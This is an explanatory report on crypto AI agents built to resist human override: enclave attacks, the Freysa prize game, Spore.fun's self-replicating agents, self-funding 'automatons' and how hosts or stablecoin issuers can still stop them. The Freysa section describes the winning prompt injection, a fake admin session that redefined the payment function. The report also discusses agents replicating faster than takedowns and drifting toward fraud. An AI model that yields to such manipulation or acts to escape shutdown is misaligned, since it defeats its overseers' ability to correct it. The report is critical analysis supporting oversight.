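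A timed release is a weaker safeguard than an off switch because nobody can trigger it early. If the agent had begun posting threats on the second day, the makers could have stopped the machine or waited five days, but they could not have corrected the program and let it continue. The timer does guard against the account staying locked forever because the makers lost interest or made a mistake.

The plan covered the account credentials but did not mention the Ethereum key. If the key stayed in the enclave, people regained control of the agent's accounts while the program kept sole control of its money.

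The release also left readers without proof of who was writing. Intel's signature on the October quote would still be genuine in December, but by then a person might have the password again. The makers mentioned a method that could have avoided this, in which the agent signs each post with its Ethereum key and readers ignore unsigned posts. Those signatures would still be good evidence after someone else took over the account, as long as only the agent had the key.

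### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine, but they are cheap to carry out. An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, estimates in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail costs about $1,000.

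TEE.fail works against Intel TDX. It can expose the secrets inside an enclave and the key that signs quotes, so an attacker can forge a quote for a program that is not in an enclave. The researchers forged a quote with a nonsensical fingerprint, and it passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that the technology is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD, which makes a competing enclave, also excludes attacks that require physical access, SecurityWeek reported. Allen and colleagues trace the weakness to a design choice that left server enclaves with less memory protection than an earlier Intel design so that they could cover far more memory with little loss of speed. No software update can restore the missing protection on existing processors. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait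 for better hardware and treats who guards the machine as a new security requirement.

A host may also learn something about a sealed program without opening the machine. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied traces of such a program's activity that the host can observe from outside. Most services that use enclaves exclude these traces from their security promises, so developers have to deal with them, with few practical tools for measuring them.

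The attacks are a particular problem for an agent like tee_hee_he because the people it was supposed to keep out ran the machine. If the server was in the makers' own office, the quote alone could not rule out that they had reached in. If they rented it in a guarded data centre, they would have needed help from someone there. There is no report that anyone attacked this agent, and the researchers published TEE.fail a year after its launch. Still, the claim that nobody can reach in now depends on nobody with physical access to the machine having tried, and an ordinary quote does not show where the machine is.

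Sakurai's remedy is for an organisation, such as a cloud company, to sign a certificate for each processor it owns, using the chip's permanent identifier. Outsiders check the certificate along with the attestation quote, which added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel's enclaves. Intel has proposed a similar scheme. Both schemes work only if the organisation keeps attackers, including any among its own staff, away from its machines.

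Such a certificate gives people more reason to believe that the agent's secrets are secure, but it also makes the agent easier to stop, because it shows which organisation hosts the agent and can switch it off.

An agent could depend less on any one host by running copies in several places, but the engineer at Ritual points out that this makes secrets harder to keep. An agent with ten copies can lose nine and keep running, but all ten machines hold its key. If each machine has an independent 2% chance of leaking the key in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Developers can split a secret so that no machine has all of it, but this slows computation and adds network traffic.

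### Freysa and the prize fund

Freysa's first game started with one instruction to the agent, never to transfer the money. According to Bitcoinist, anyone could pay to send it a message, with 70% of each fee going into the prize and 30% to the developers. Early messages cost around $10, and the price rose with each one towards a cap of $4,500. Willison examined the game's published code and instructions in *0xfreysa/agent* and found that the model had access to a function that would pay the whole fund to the sender and end the game.

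Coinspeaker's *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole* quotes a post from the agent's X account announcing that 195 players had sent 482 messages, the last of which won. The prize was 13.19 ether, according to Alea Research. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* valued it at $47,316.05 and Willison at around $45,000, probably because they used different prices for ether. The winning message cost $449.22, according to The Block. If fees supplied the whole prize, the developers' share came to about $20,000.

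The winner, known as p0pular.eth, pretended to open a new session with administrator powers, told the model that the payment function was for accepting incoming money, and then offered a $100 contribution. The model called the function to accept the contribution, and the program sent the fund to the player.

The developers had told the model never to make the transfer, but the program contained a working payment function and left the decision to the model. The Decoder wrote that they had "explicitly programmed" the agent never to do it, but nothing in the code prevented it. If the code had limited each payment to 1 ether, the same message would have won 1 ether instead of 13.19.

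Only one of 482 attempts succeeded, but when an agent controls all the money, a single failure can lose everything. If a model refuses 999 out of every 1,000 manipulative messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because players can study the instructions and learn from earlier failures. The game tested one model in 2024, so it doesn't establish a failure rate for other models, but any agent that holds money and reads messages from strangers is more likely to fail at least once as attempts accumulate.

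The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the payout as an incident, under the title *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024). The entry's AI-generated summary calls the transfer "unauthorized", which is strange because the game's rules promised the fund to whoever could obtain it. Freysa was manipulated, but the people who lost money had paid to take part.

### What Freysa's makers could still change

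The makers chose the instructions, prices and payment function, and ran the service that delivered messages to the model. Players could study the published code, but the makers could still change it. Without a signed attestation from a secure enclave, players also had to trust that the server was running the published version.

Freysa's makers could probably have paused the first game or rewritten the agent's instructions, though there is no sign that they did. Accounts often describe the agent as sealed. *Freysa*, by onchainlu, describes a design in which a TEE keeps the agent's keys out of human reach, but does not establish that the first game ran that way. A roadmap on the marketplace OpenSea, apparently the project's own, places "The First Truly Sovereign Agent" in a second phase, after the initial release.

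Freysa's makers certainly controlled the later rounds, which they ran with new rules. IQ.wiki's *Freysa AI* lists four more prizes, ranging from $6,842 to $20,843. onchainlu writes that each weakness the players found would help improve the agent's security, and such improvements require someone who can change the agent.

The planned framework would also let sealed agents update their own code securely. A developer of such systems told Hu and colleagues that his company's key management lets one key holder, several holders together or a vote recorded on a blockchain decide on updates. Whoever decides can redirect the agent, just as whoever can change the address in a proxy contract can redirect its users.

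An enclave would not have stopped p0pular.eth. It protects a program from people who try to read its memory or alter its code, but the winning message arrived through the channel that the makers had opened to the public. The program ran as written, and an attestation quote would have confirmed that. Truth Terminal's admirers also tried to persuade it to give away its tokens, but the model could reach the wallet only through Ayrey. A fully sealed agent has no such intermediary, so a stranger with the right message can direct a payment that the makers can neither order nor prevent.

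## Spore.fun (from 2024): agents that issue tokens and create successors

Spore.fun is an experiment in which AI agents issue memecoins to pay for their own computing and create new agents if the coins do well. Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala, launched it with his team on 25 December 2024. Phala runs a decentralized compute network whose machines contain TEEs, the kind of sealed hardware that tee_hee_he used. The first agent's line reached a fifth generation within months, but by May 2025 only the first agent was still running. Its X account has not posted since January 2026.

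### The rules of the game

Marvin Tong wrote in his launch post, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024), that he wanted to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of thinking as well as people can. He believed that any AI designed by people would share their limits, so programs should breed, mutate and compete instead. He also warned that the game was "not designed to make you rich".

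The project had ten rules, which 0xjs lists in full in an article for a Chinese financial news site. The first is that only AI may create AI, although people had to create the first agent. Other rules require agents to earn their own resources, pass on their traits with random changes, and self-destruct if they fail.

The agents ran on Eliza (also called ElizaOS), free software that gives a language model a memory and lets it post on social media and use a wallet. Each agent had a settings file, which the project called its genome, covering such things as how often it posted. An agent's life was supposed to go like this:

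1. The agent issues a token on pump.fun and buys 10.1% of the supply. It keeps 10% and gives 0.1% to ai16z DAO, a project by Eliza's creator.
2. It sets up its own X login inside the TEE, posts to attract buyers, and pays rent to Phala's network from its wallet.
3. If the token reaches a valuation of $500,000, the agent sells a small part of its holding, worth 10 SOL (Solana's currency), to fund the next generation. It then creates new agents with altered copies of its settings. Each child issues a token of its own and gives the parent 5% of the supply.
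4. An agent that fails deletes itself, and its remaining money goes back into the experiment.

Accounts of the last two steps differ. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes the rules as of early January 2025. Under those rules, an agent that reaches $500,000 may have two children, and its token holders vote on the children's traits and purpose. An agent "dies" when its valuation falls below a level the paper does not specify, and its parent receives whatever is left in its wallet. In *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), an agent instead dies if it does not reach $500,000 within a set period, such as 14 days, and its money goes to a shared treasury. The developers may have changed the rules between the two accounts. The vote also fits badly with the first rule, since people who choose a child's traits help create it.

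The first agent's coin has a supply of one billion tokens, so a valuation of $500,000 requires a price of only $0.0005. The agent's 10% would then be worth $50,000 on paper, and 5% of a child's tokens at the same price would be worth another $25,000. To pay rent, the agent has to find buyers for some of these tokens, and selling them lowers the price its survival depends on.

An agent could therefore stop running in two ways. Its code included a self-destruct rule, which would end it even if it had plenty of money left. It would also stop if it ran out of money, because no machine on the network would run it for free. A supporter could prevent either outcome by buying enough of the token.

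### Fourteen agents in five generations

Hu and Rong's case study, published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on artificial life, is the most detailed account of what happened. From January to April 2025 they collected about 17,200 posts by the first agent, 946 of them original and the rest replies. They also used Solana's public records to trace token launches, prices and payments across the generations, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each.

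The first agent, whose token is called SPORE, created two successors, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth, for a total of 14. On 18 May 2025 only the first was still alive. Its token was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072. The study says that "external pressures" had stopped the line from growing, but does not explain why each of the other 13 died.

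One of those pressures came from automated traders known as snipers, whose conduct Hu and Rong call "opportunistic predation". On pump.fun, a token's price rises by a formula as people buy it, so the earliest buyers pay least. Snipers watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought a child's first tokens in the same block of transactions as the launch. This drove other buyers away and left the child with little money. According to the study, snipers wiped out "Generation 1", apparently an early round of children, since the first agent survived.

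The developers responded by having a parent split its money across seven launches and keep the token that snipers had affected least. Legitimate buyers could easily choose one of the six it dropped, and they complained of a "pre-announced rug" (a "rug" is when promoters abandon a token after selling it). A later version launched tokens at random, dropped any with suspicious early purchases, and published a token's address only once the buying looked natural.

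Other outsiders interfered with what the agents wrote. An agent stored every reply and mention it received and drew on them for later posts. Trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent would start repeating it too. The enclave did not prevent this, just as it would not have stopped the message that won Freysa's prize.

Hu and Rong were most struck that Adam and Eve, which had identical code, responded differently when a developer proposed adding traits suggested by people to their offspring. Adam's account posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve's welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote separate rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants would launch quickly and without protection from snipers, in the hope of a few big successes among many failures. Eve's would accept people's proposals, limit how much any one person could contribute,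 and set aside fixed shares of their money for trading reserves, running costs and payments to the parent.

### What a single run can show

The study's main question comes from artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software. In earlier experiments such as Tierra and Avida, small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed inside a computer. They evolved surprising strategies, including parasitism, but after a while nothing fundamentally new appeared. Some researchers suspect that lasting novelty requires an open system, one that keeps receiving new input from outside. Spore.fun's agents constantly received such input from traders, trolls and rival bots.

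Hu and Rong saw agents issue tokens, post and start further agents as the rules described, and one run is enough to show that this is possible. They also report that the agents funded themselves as designed, but they do not compare any agent's income with its rent.

Nobody ran a closed version of Spore.fun for comparison, so a single run cannot show that openness produced more novelty than a closed system would have. The run also covered only five generations. Tierra and Avida had an early burst of novelty too, so a few months of an arms race with snipers is no evidence that the novelty would have lasted.

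It also cannot show that the token price selected better agents. The $500,000 target was a preset benchmark, and the market supplied each agent's score, although *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a paper on groups of language-model agents, emphasises that the pressure in Spore.fun came from markets and attention instead of preset benchmarks. The score depended heavily on timing. One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that money poured into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed, before either agent had done much to earn it.

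Natural selection also needs successful parents to pass on whatever made them successful. The first agent did far better than any of its descendants, even though they started from its settings. Being first and the launch publicity probably helped it more than anything in its genome. The developers could have tested whether the agents' behaviour mattered by launching some tokens with similar names but no agent behind them. If those had reached $500,000 as often as the agents' tokens did, it would have shown that the behaviour made little difference.

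The split between Adam and Eve has a similar problem. Hu and Rong attribute it to the agents' different experiences, stored in their memories. But a language model can give different answers to the same question even when its memory is the same. If every copy of the agent had a 50% chance of opposing the proposal, two copies with identical memories would disagree half the time. A fair test would put the question to many copies with the same memory and many with different memories, then check whether the second group disagreed among themselves more often. It was also Tong who turned two posts into two sets of economic rules.

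The study relies on two developers for much of its inside information, and all the posts it counted came from the first agent. It also sometimes overstates what other projects did, for example by crediting Truth Terminal with issuing GOAT. Its figures from Solana's ledger are more reliable because anyone can check them.

### Could anyone end an agent?

Phala advertised Spore.fun as evolution "without human intervention". Hu and Rong went further in *Sovereign Agents*. They called it a "near-maximally sovereign configuration" and wrote that even the original developers could not terminate a running agent or access its private keys.

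Their own case study contradicts the claim about termination. It says that the developers had a "killswitch" that could end any agent at will. Elsewhere the study uses the same word for the self-destruction of failed agents, but this passage is about how people can override an agent. *Sovereign Agents* does not mention the switch or say that the developers had removed it. The claim about keys is easier to believe, since the agents kept them in enclaves.

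The developers could also change what the agents did. Parents launched their children's tokens, so to add the defences against snipers, the developers must have changed either the parents' code or a service the parents relied on. In both cases people redirected the experiment while it was running. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the line might have died out without such help, but that the help meant the agents were no longer evolving entirely in the wild.

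Several other parties had some power over the agents as well:

| Control point | Who could use it | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' software | The developers | New launch procedures; no report that they used the kill switch |
| The computing network | Phala; the owner of each machine | None |
| The language model | Whoever ran it | None |
| The X accounts | X | Limits on all accounts; no report of a suspension |
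| The token market | Traders and trading platforms | Snipers ruined launches; buyers later left |

Hu and Rong regard a decentralized compute network as a source of resilience, because an agent can move if the owner of one machine unplugs it. But Spore.fun's agents all used Phala, the network Tong had founded. Moving between its machines would not have protected them if Phala had decided to stop serving them, assuming its rules allowed that.

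According to the study, the language model also ran inside Phala's network. If so, no outside company could refuse the agents' requests, whereas OpenRouter could have refused tee_hee_he's. But all the agents used the same model, so a fault in it or the loss of access to it would have affected them all at once.

X had the clearest means of cutting an agent off from its buyers, because suspending the agent's account would have removed its main way of persuading people to buy its token. X's limit of 2,400 posts a day did little to constrain the first agent, which averaged about 140 a day during the study. X also requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its programming interface, and in April 2025 it introduced a policy against inauthentic accounts that it could have applied to the agents.

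### How the money ran down

SPORE's price peaked a week after launch and then collapsed. The table shows the token's total value and what the agent's original 10% share would have been worth.

| Date | Value of all SPORE tokens | Value of a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| Six days after launch | $40 million | $4 million |
| 1 January 2025 (peak) | $81 million | $8.1 million |
| 18 May 2025 | $1.1 million | $110,000 |
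| July 2025 | $561,000 | $56,100 |
| Late November 2026 | $61,600 | $6,160 |

The first figure comes from 0xjs and the third from Hu and Rong. Mobula's *Spore* page gives the price for July 2025, and CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* gives the peak and the latest price. The agent's reported holdings were $4.3 million on the first date and $114,072 in May, both close to the value of a 10% share, so its wallet probably contained little except its own token. If the agent had sold more of its tokens for a stablecoin at the peak, it could have paid rent for much longer, but a large sale might have made the price collapse sooner.

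By late November 2026, the token's value had fallen 99.92% from its peak, and about seven cents' worth was traded in a day. Solana Compass, a website about the Solana network, reports that the agent has not posted on X since January 2026 but gives no cause. The *Spore* entry in The Grid's directory of blockchain projects still described the platform as active and live in July 2026, perhaps because nobody had updated it.

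Loss of interest is the best explanation for the token's collapse. Nearly 99% of the fall from the peak had happened by May 2025, when the agent was still posting, and there is no report that a regulator, X or Phala acted against the project. The reason the agent later went silent is less certain. It may have run out of money for its server, its developers may have stopped maintaining it, or it may have lost access to X. It could also still be running without posting. Snipers and falling prices probably shut down most of the 13 descendants, either by triggering the self-destruct rule or by leaving them unable to pay for a server.

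Even if lack of money ended all of these agents, it would be a poor safeguard against a harmful one. Nobody can choose when it takes effect, and it depends on traders' interest in an agent's token rather than on the damage the agent does. A harmful agent with a popular token could have paid for its server for longer than a harmless agent with an unpopular one. Like GOAT, the tokens can also exist without an agent, and about 18,470 holders still had SPORE in November 2026.

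## Agents meant to pay for their own servers

Spore.fun's developers expected its agents to pay for their servers by selling memecoins. Bitcoin users were already discussing a different plan by 2011, in which a program would sell something useful, such as file storage, and pay for its hosting from the income. In February 2026 a developer, Sigil Wen, announced an AI agent that he said earned its own existence, but he has been vague about how any copy of it makes money.

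### Two early designs

Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces the idea to a forum post by the user julz. Gregory Maxwell, a bitcoin developer, took it further in the same discussion. In *StorJ*, Maxwell (2011) imagined a file-sharing site whose customers send at least enough bitcoin for 24 hours of storage and one download. Further days and downloads reduce the remaining balance. If it falls below zero, the site blocks downloads and eventually deletes the file. Anyone can pay to keep a file online.

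The site has no owner. Its program rents space from hosting companies that accept bitcoin and uses its profits to start more copies of itself. Each copy bases its prices on its own costs, so copies with cheap hosting can undercut the others. The program can also pay people for work it cannot do, such as designing its web pages, and keep whichever design brings in more business.

Maxwell accepted that software in 2011 could not find new hosts on its own, so his program pays people to find them. An investor proposes a host and puts up more than it costs to start a copy there. The parent program tests the copy, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits. Because the program can't detect a bad proposal, the terms have to make cheating unprofitable. If customers complain, the parent shuts the copy down and keeps the investor's money. If the copy does well, the investor gets the money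 back with interest and the copy becomes independent.

Maxwell wrote that StorJ would deal with people "as a peer, not as a tool". It would still need customers, investors and willing hosts, and he recognised that a dishonest host could steal its wallet. Developers later used trusted execution environments (TEEs) to address this risk. The storage company Storj took its name from the essay, according to Hypepotamus' *Startup Storj Rethinks Object Storage with Their Open Source Network*, but people run the company.

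A decade later, three researchers at the company Alternative Machine described "agents" that need no server of their own because they are smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024, *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, written in 2022). The agents use no language model. Each contract sells non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which record who owns a digital item, in this case a picture of a branching figure that the contract generates from its own settings. When a contract has collected enough ether, it can create a copy of itself with small random changes, so contracts whose pictures sell well leave more descendants.

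An Ethereum contract cannot start a transaction, so someone outside has to call it. The researchers gave people a reason to do so by having the contract pay callers more than they spent on the call. The caller chooses when to call, but the code determines what happens. The researchers wrote that after deployment they would not control the contracts and would be "on equal footing with them", providing services such as a sales website, as anyone else could.

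In a 2022 trial on Rinkeby, a network for testing Ethereum programs, the population reached 225 contracts. The trial showed that the code worked, but it could not show that the contracts would earn enough to cover their costs, because ether on a test network has no market value. The contracts also shared a weakness with the Parity wallets, because they all relied on one other contract for their working code.

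An agent that cannot pay its hosting bill loses its server, while a contract that runs out of ether stays on the ledger and can resume after someone buys a picture.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human participation. Their four levels of independence are:

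- **Tool-assisted:** a human sponsor pays for everything.
- **Economically self-sustained:** the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account.
- **Replication-persistent:** the agent can also set up copies of itself elsewhere, so the loss of one host does not end it.
- **Fully self-sovereign:** the agent can also change its methods and code when, for example, a platform changes its rules.

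An agent counts as self-sustained if its expected revenue over some period, E[R], is at least as large as its costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The agent has to pay for running its language model (called inference), outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. If it spends $90 a week on the model, $15 on tools, $20 on a server, $5 on fees and $38 on failed attempts, it has to earn $168 a week, or $24 a day, to break even.

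An agent that covers its costs on average can still run out of money. Suppose the same agent has a one-in-ten chance each week of getting a job worth $1,680 and otherwise earns nothing. Its average income is $168 a week. If it starts with $1,680, which pays for ten weeks, the chance that it gets no job in that time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

An agent using a cheap model could plausibly run for around $24 a day. Qu and colleagues cite a report by MiniMax, a company that makes language models, that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, though they note that advanced agent software can be very expensive to run. As evidence of income, they cite one person's LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At $24 a day, the week's costs would be $168, leaving $32. But these earnings cover only one week, and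 Qu and colleagues don't say what the agent spent. They accept that there is still little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods.

For the replication-persistent level, their condition is that new copies start running faster than other people can take existing ones down.

Qu and colleagues also consider who would keep the copies' earnings. If the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can withdraw the money they need to run. If every copy has its own wallet, the developer gives up both the profits and that control. In a mixed arrangement, each copy keeps its own wallet and passes some of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect that the arrangements in which developers profit will appear first. If so, many early self-funding agents will have an identifiable person who profits from them, and some will have a person who can cut off their funds.

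### A large gift in place of an income

An agent can run at a loss for years if somebody gives it enough money. At $24 a day, a year costs $8,760, so $500,000 in stable funds would last about 57 years with no income. If the agent could also earn about 1.75% interest a year, the interest would cover its costs indefinitely.

This makes gifts like those sent to Truth Terminal's wallet important, even though that agent could not spend the money itself. An agent with no useful skill could outlast a competent one that started with an empty wallet. But such gifts often arrive as tokens whose price can collapse. The table is based on an agent that starts with $500,000 worth of tokens and is assumed to sell them only after their price falls.

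| Change in the token's price | Value left | How long it lasts at $24 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | 57 years |
| Falls by 95% | $25,000 | 2 years and 10 months |
| Falls by 99.92%, as SPORE did | $400 | Under 17 days |

These are paper values, and a real sale could bring in less. Selling early for a stablecoin would avoid the fall but make the agent depend on the stablecoin's issuer. The calculation also assumes costs stay at $24 a day for decades, which no host or model provider has promised.

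### How machines pay each other

To buy its own computing, an agent needs sellers who will accept money from software. Banks and card networks ask for identity documents that an agent does not have. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that blockchains avoid this problem because anyone who generates a key can start making payments. Blockchains could also make very small payments practical. Xu imagines an agent paying a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model, when a card processor's minimum fee of about 30 cents would be 300 times the price.

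According to Allen and colleagues, the web's basic protocol originally included a code, 402, meaning "Payment Required". Browsers were supposed to pay a few cents for a page, but people found it too much trouble to decide whether each page was worth the price. Software can apply a spending rule instead of asking its owner about each payment.

A newer protocol, x402, uses the old code for payments between programs. A program requests a service, the server replies with the code and a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment attached. Most of these payments use stablecoins, because a seller who charges a tenth of a cent needs a currency with a stable value. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, lets site owners charge AI companies' programs for reading their pages. Allen and colleagues think payments between agents are a promising use for cryptocurrency,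 but say its supporters still need to show with figures that it works better than centralized alternatives.

### Conway Research's automaton

On 17 February 2026, Wen claimed on X to have built the first AI that could pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself without human help, CryptoRank reported. His project, Conway Research, called the agent an automaton and published its code for anyone to use. According to the project's description, the automaton stops existing if it cannot pay.

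*Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that most of the parts already existed. The agent wakes at set intervals, looks for work and checks its wallet. It cuts spending when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. COAI, a site that published a position paper on the project, adds that the agent creates its own Ethereum wallet, can change its own code and, if it does well enough, can start "child" agents.

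The new part was Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and access to language models for stablecoins. It requires no account, identity check or human registration. Three days after Wen's announcement, Christopher wrote that nobody had verified whether it could do this at any meaningful scale.

People paid for much of the experiment. Wen said he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud himself. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with him, mentions the danger of agents "burning through user funds", so users evidently supplied money too. The summary describes the project as having no announced funding and no company behind it.

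MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a report that more than 18,000 agents had registered within days. That count doesn't measure how many ran for long or earned anything. Other people launched a token called CONWAY, whose total value briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. Its promoters said part of the transaction fees would go to Wen. If he received them, speculators were helping to fund a project meant to show that agents could pay for themselves.

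Christopher, MEXC and TBPN Digest do not identify any automaton that covered its costs. Wen argued that agents with profitable strategies, for example on the betting market Polymarket, do not advertise them, just as human traders do not. That may be true, but someone whose project had no profitable agents could give the same explanation. An operator could publish an agent's total income and costs without revealing how it made money. Wen expects most attempts to fail and a few to do very well.

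An automaton on Conway Cloud also had a host that could shut it down. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes the automaton as having an open-source "body" but a closed-source "vital system". Anyone could copy the agent's code, but Wen's project supplied the servers and model access that kept it running. If an agent could not pay any other supplier, it depended on Conway Cloud as much as an ordinary agent depends on its sponsor.

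Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had once written a series of articles on self-funding programs, which he called decentralized autonomous corporations. He replied to Wen, "Bro, this is wrong." According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, Buterin was mainly worried about the "feedback distance" between people and AI systems. An agent that acts for a long time before anyone corrects it has longer to pursue the wrong goal. He thought even today's more limited systems often produce low-quality material instead of solving useful problems.

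Buterin also objected that agents described as sovereign usually depend on models from a few large companies. That dependence partly offsets his worry about feedback, because the company supplying an agent's model can cut the agent off. But the company may not know what the agent is doing, or may have no reason to intervene while the agent is paying.

Nader Dabit, a software executive, defended the project, arguing that cryptocurrency has advanced through strange experiments whose value only became clear later. Christopher agreed that people should try such things but wanted them to do it in controlled settings. Dabit's defence is strongest when the experimenters bear the losses themselves. Buterin's objection concerns agents that also affect other people, and a controlled trial would address much of it.

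### Can agents earn a living?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do real freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, an online job market, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average project price of $632.60 and a median of $200.

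When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues quoted that figure in April 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a later result of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

Nobody pays the agents in this test, but the results allow a rough estimate of what they could earn. For each model, the table shows the success rate multiplied by the average price, next to the most the testers let the model spend on one project.

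| Model | Success rate | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

Fable 5 completes the most projects, but the cheaper Opus 4.8 comes closer to covering its costs. The estimate may be too low, because the testers chose limits that most projects would not reach, and a working agent could choose only the jobs it does well. It may also be too high, because it assumes that models succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. If every project paid the median $200, Fable 5 would earn about $32 per attempt. That is still about twice what a 2.5% success rate gives at the average price, about $16 per attempt, so agents have moved much closer to breaking even in under a year.

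A working agent would also have to find clients, agree on terms and deal with complaints, but the index leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, point out that tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. An agent whose clients rejected more than five out of every six deliveries would soon have trouble getting more work.

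Agents are also poor at telling when their work is bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A client who opened the files would probably refuse to pay, and the agent would already have spent money on the job.

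The market for small jobs is also shrinking. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance work, reports that Upwork's managers said AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. The median project in the index is in that range. Upwork's entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for its whole market. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the first quarter, but average income per contract fell by 13%.

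Judging by these figures, self-funding agents may struggle to make a profit even if models improve. A client who can run the same model has little reason to pay an agent to run it. An agent doesn't pay for food or housing, so it can charge less than a person, but so can every other agent using that model. Competition could push the price down to roughly the cost of the computing, leaving agents little to save. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent only needs to be profitable in a narrow field or for some of the time. That is reasonable, although a profitable field will attract other agents too.

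Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to earn more may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They think training models to respect legal and ethical limits would reduce the risk but not remove it. The pressure would be greatest on an agent that could not earn enough honestly to keep running.

### Refusing service and freezing money

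Hosts can refuse to rent a server to an agent even if it has the money to pay. Qu and colleagues argue that companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent can turn to other suppliers or other countries. Their argument has merit, since a ban works only if every host refuses, and each host has a reason to accept a customer who pays on time.

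Stopping one self-funding agent is easier than preventing all of them, because only the hosts it uses have to act. If only one copy is running, its host can stop it, however much money it has. The money can't restart the agent by itself, because a person or a running program has to sign the next payment.

Identity checks are another obstacle. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which AI models completed many of the steps needed to set up copies on outside servers but not the whole process, and had particular trouble with identity verification. Later models may do better, and the checks only help where hosts use them. Conway Cloud advertised that it had none. A human sponsor could also pass a check and rent the server for the agent, but the host would then have a name to give investigators.

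Stablecoin issuers can intervene without finding the server. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, whose coins are among those used for x402 payments, freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. If the agent with 57 years of funding held all its money in one of these coins, a freeze could leave it unable to pay its next bill. It would then stop running when its prepaid hosting ended, unless someone else paid.

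The agent could instead hold ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them, but their prices can fall steeply. Money stable enough for a budget lasting decades is therefore usually money a company can freeze. Allen and colleagues mention DAI as a decentralized alternative but say a handful of regulated companies issue most stablecoins.

Qu and colleagues suggest freezing or seizing an agent's funds as a legal remedy, while keeping the people who enable or profit from it liable as well. Investigators would first have to learn which address belongs to the agent. If the agent pays its host directly on a public blockchain, the payment records could help identify it, because anyone who knows the host's address can trace payments between the host and the agent's wallet in either direction.

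## Why builders give up the off switch, and the safeguards proposed

Builders who want an agent that nobody can override mostly say they are protecting its users from other people, including the builders themselves. Critics reply that language models make mistakes and somebody has to be able to correct them. Several safeguards would keep part of the protection and limit the damage from mistakes, but most give someone some power over the agent again.

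### What builders told the interviewers

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference. The speakers included Vitalik Buterin and Shaw Walters, a co-founder of ElizaOS.

Most of the interviewees were developers, founders or researchers. Five worked for companies that supply decentralized computing or similar infrastructure, so they had a commercial interest in agents that need it. Hu and colleagues recruited some participants through earlier ones, which they acknowledge tends to bring in people with similar backgrounds. The study is good evidence of why enthusiasts build these agents, but it doesn't show how common their views are or what the agents' users think.

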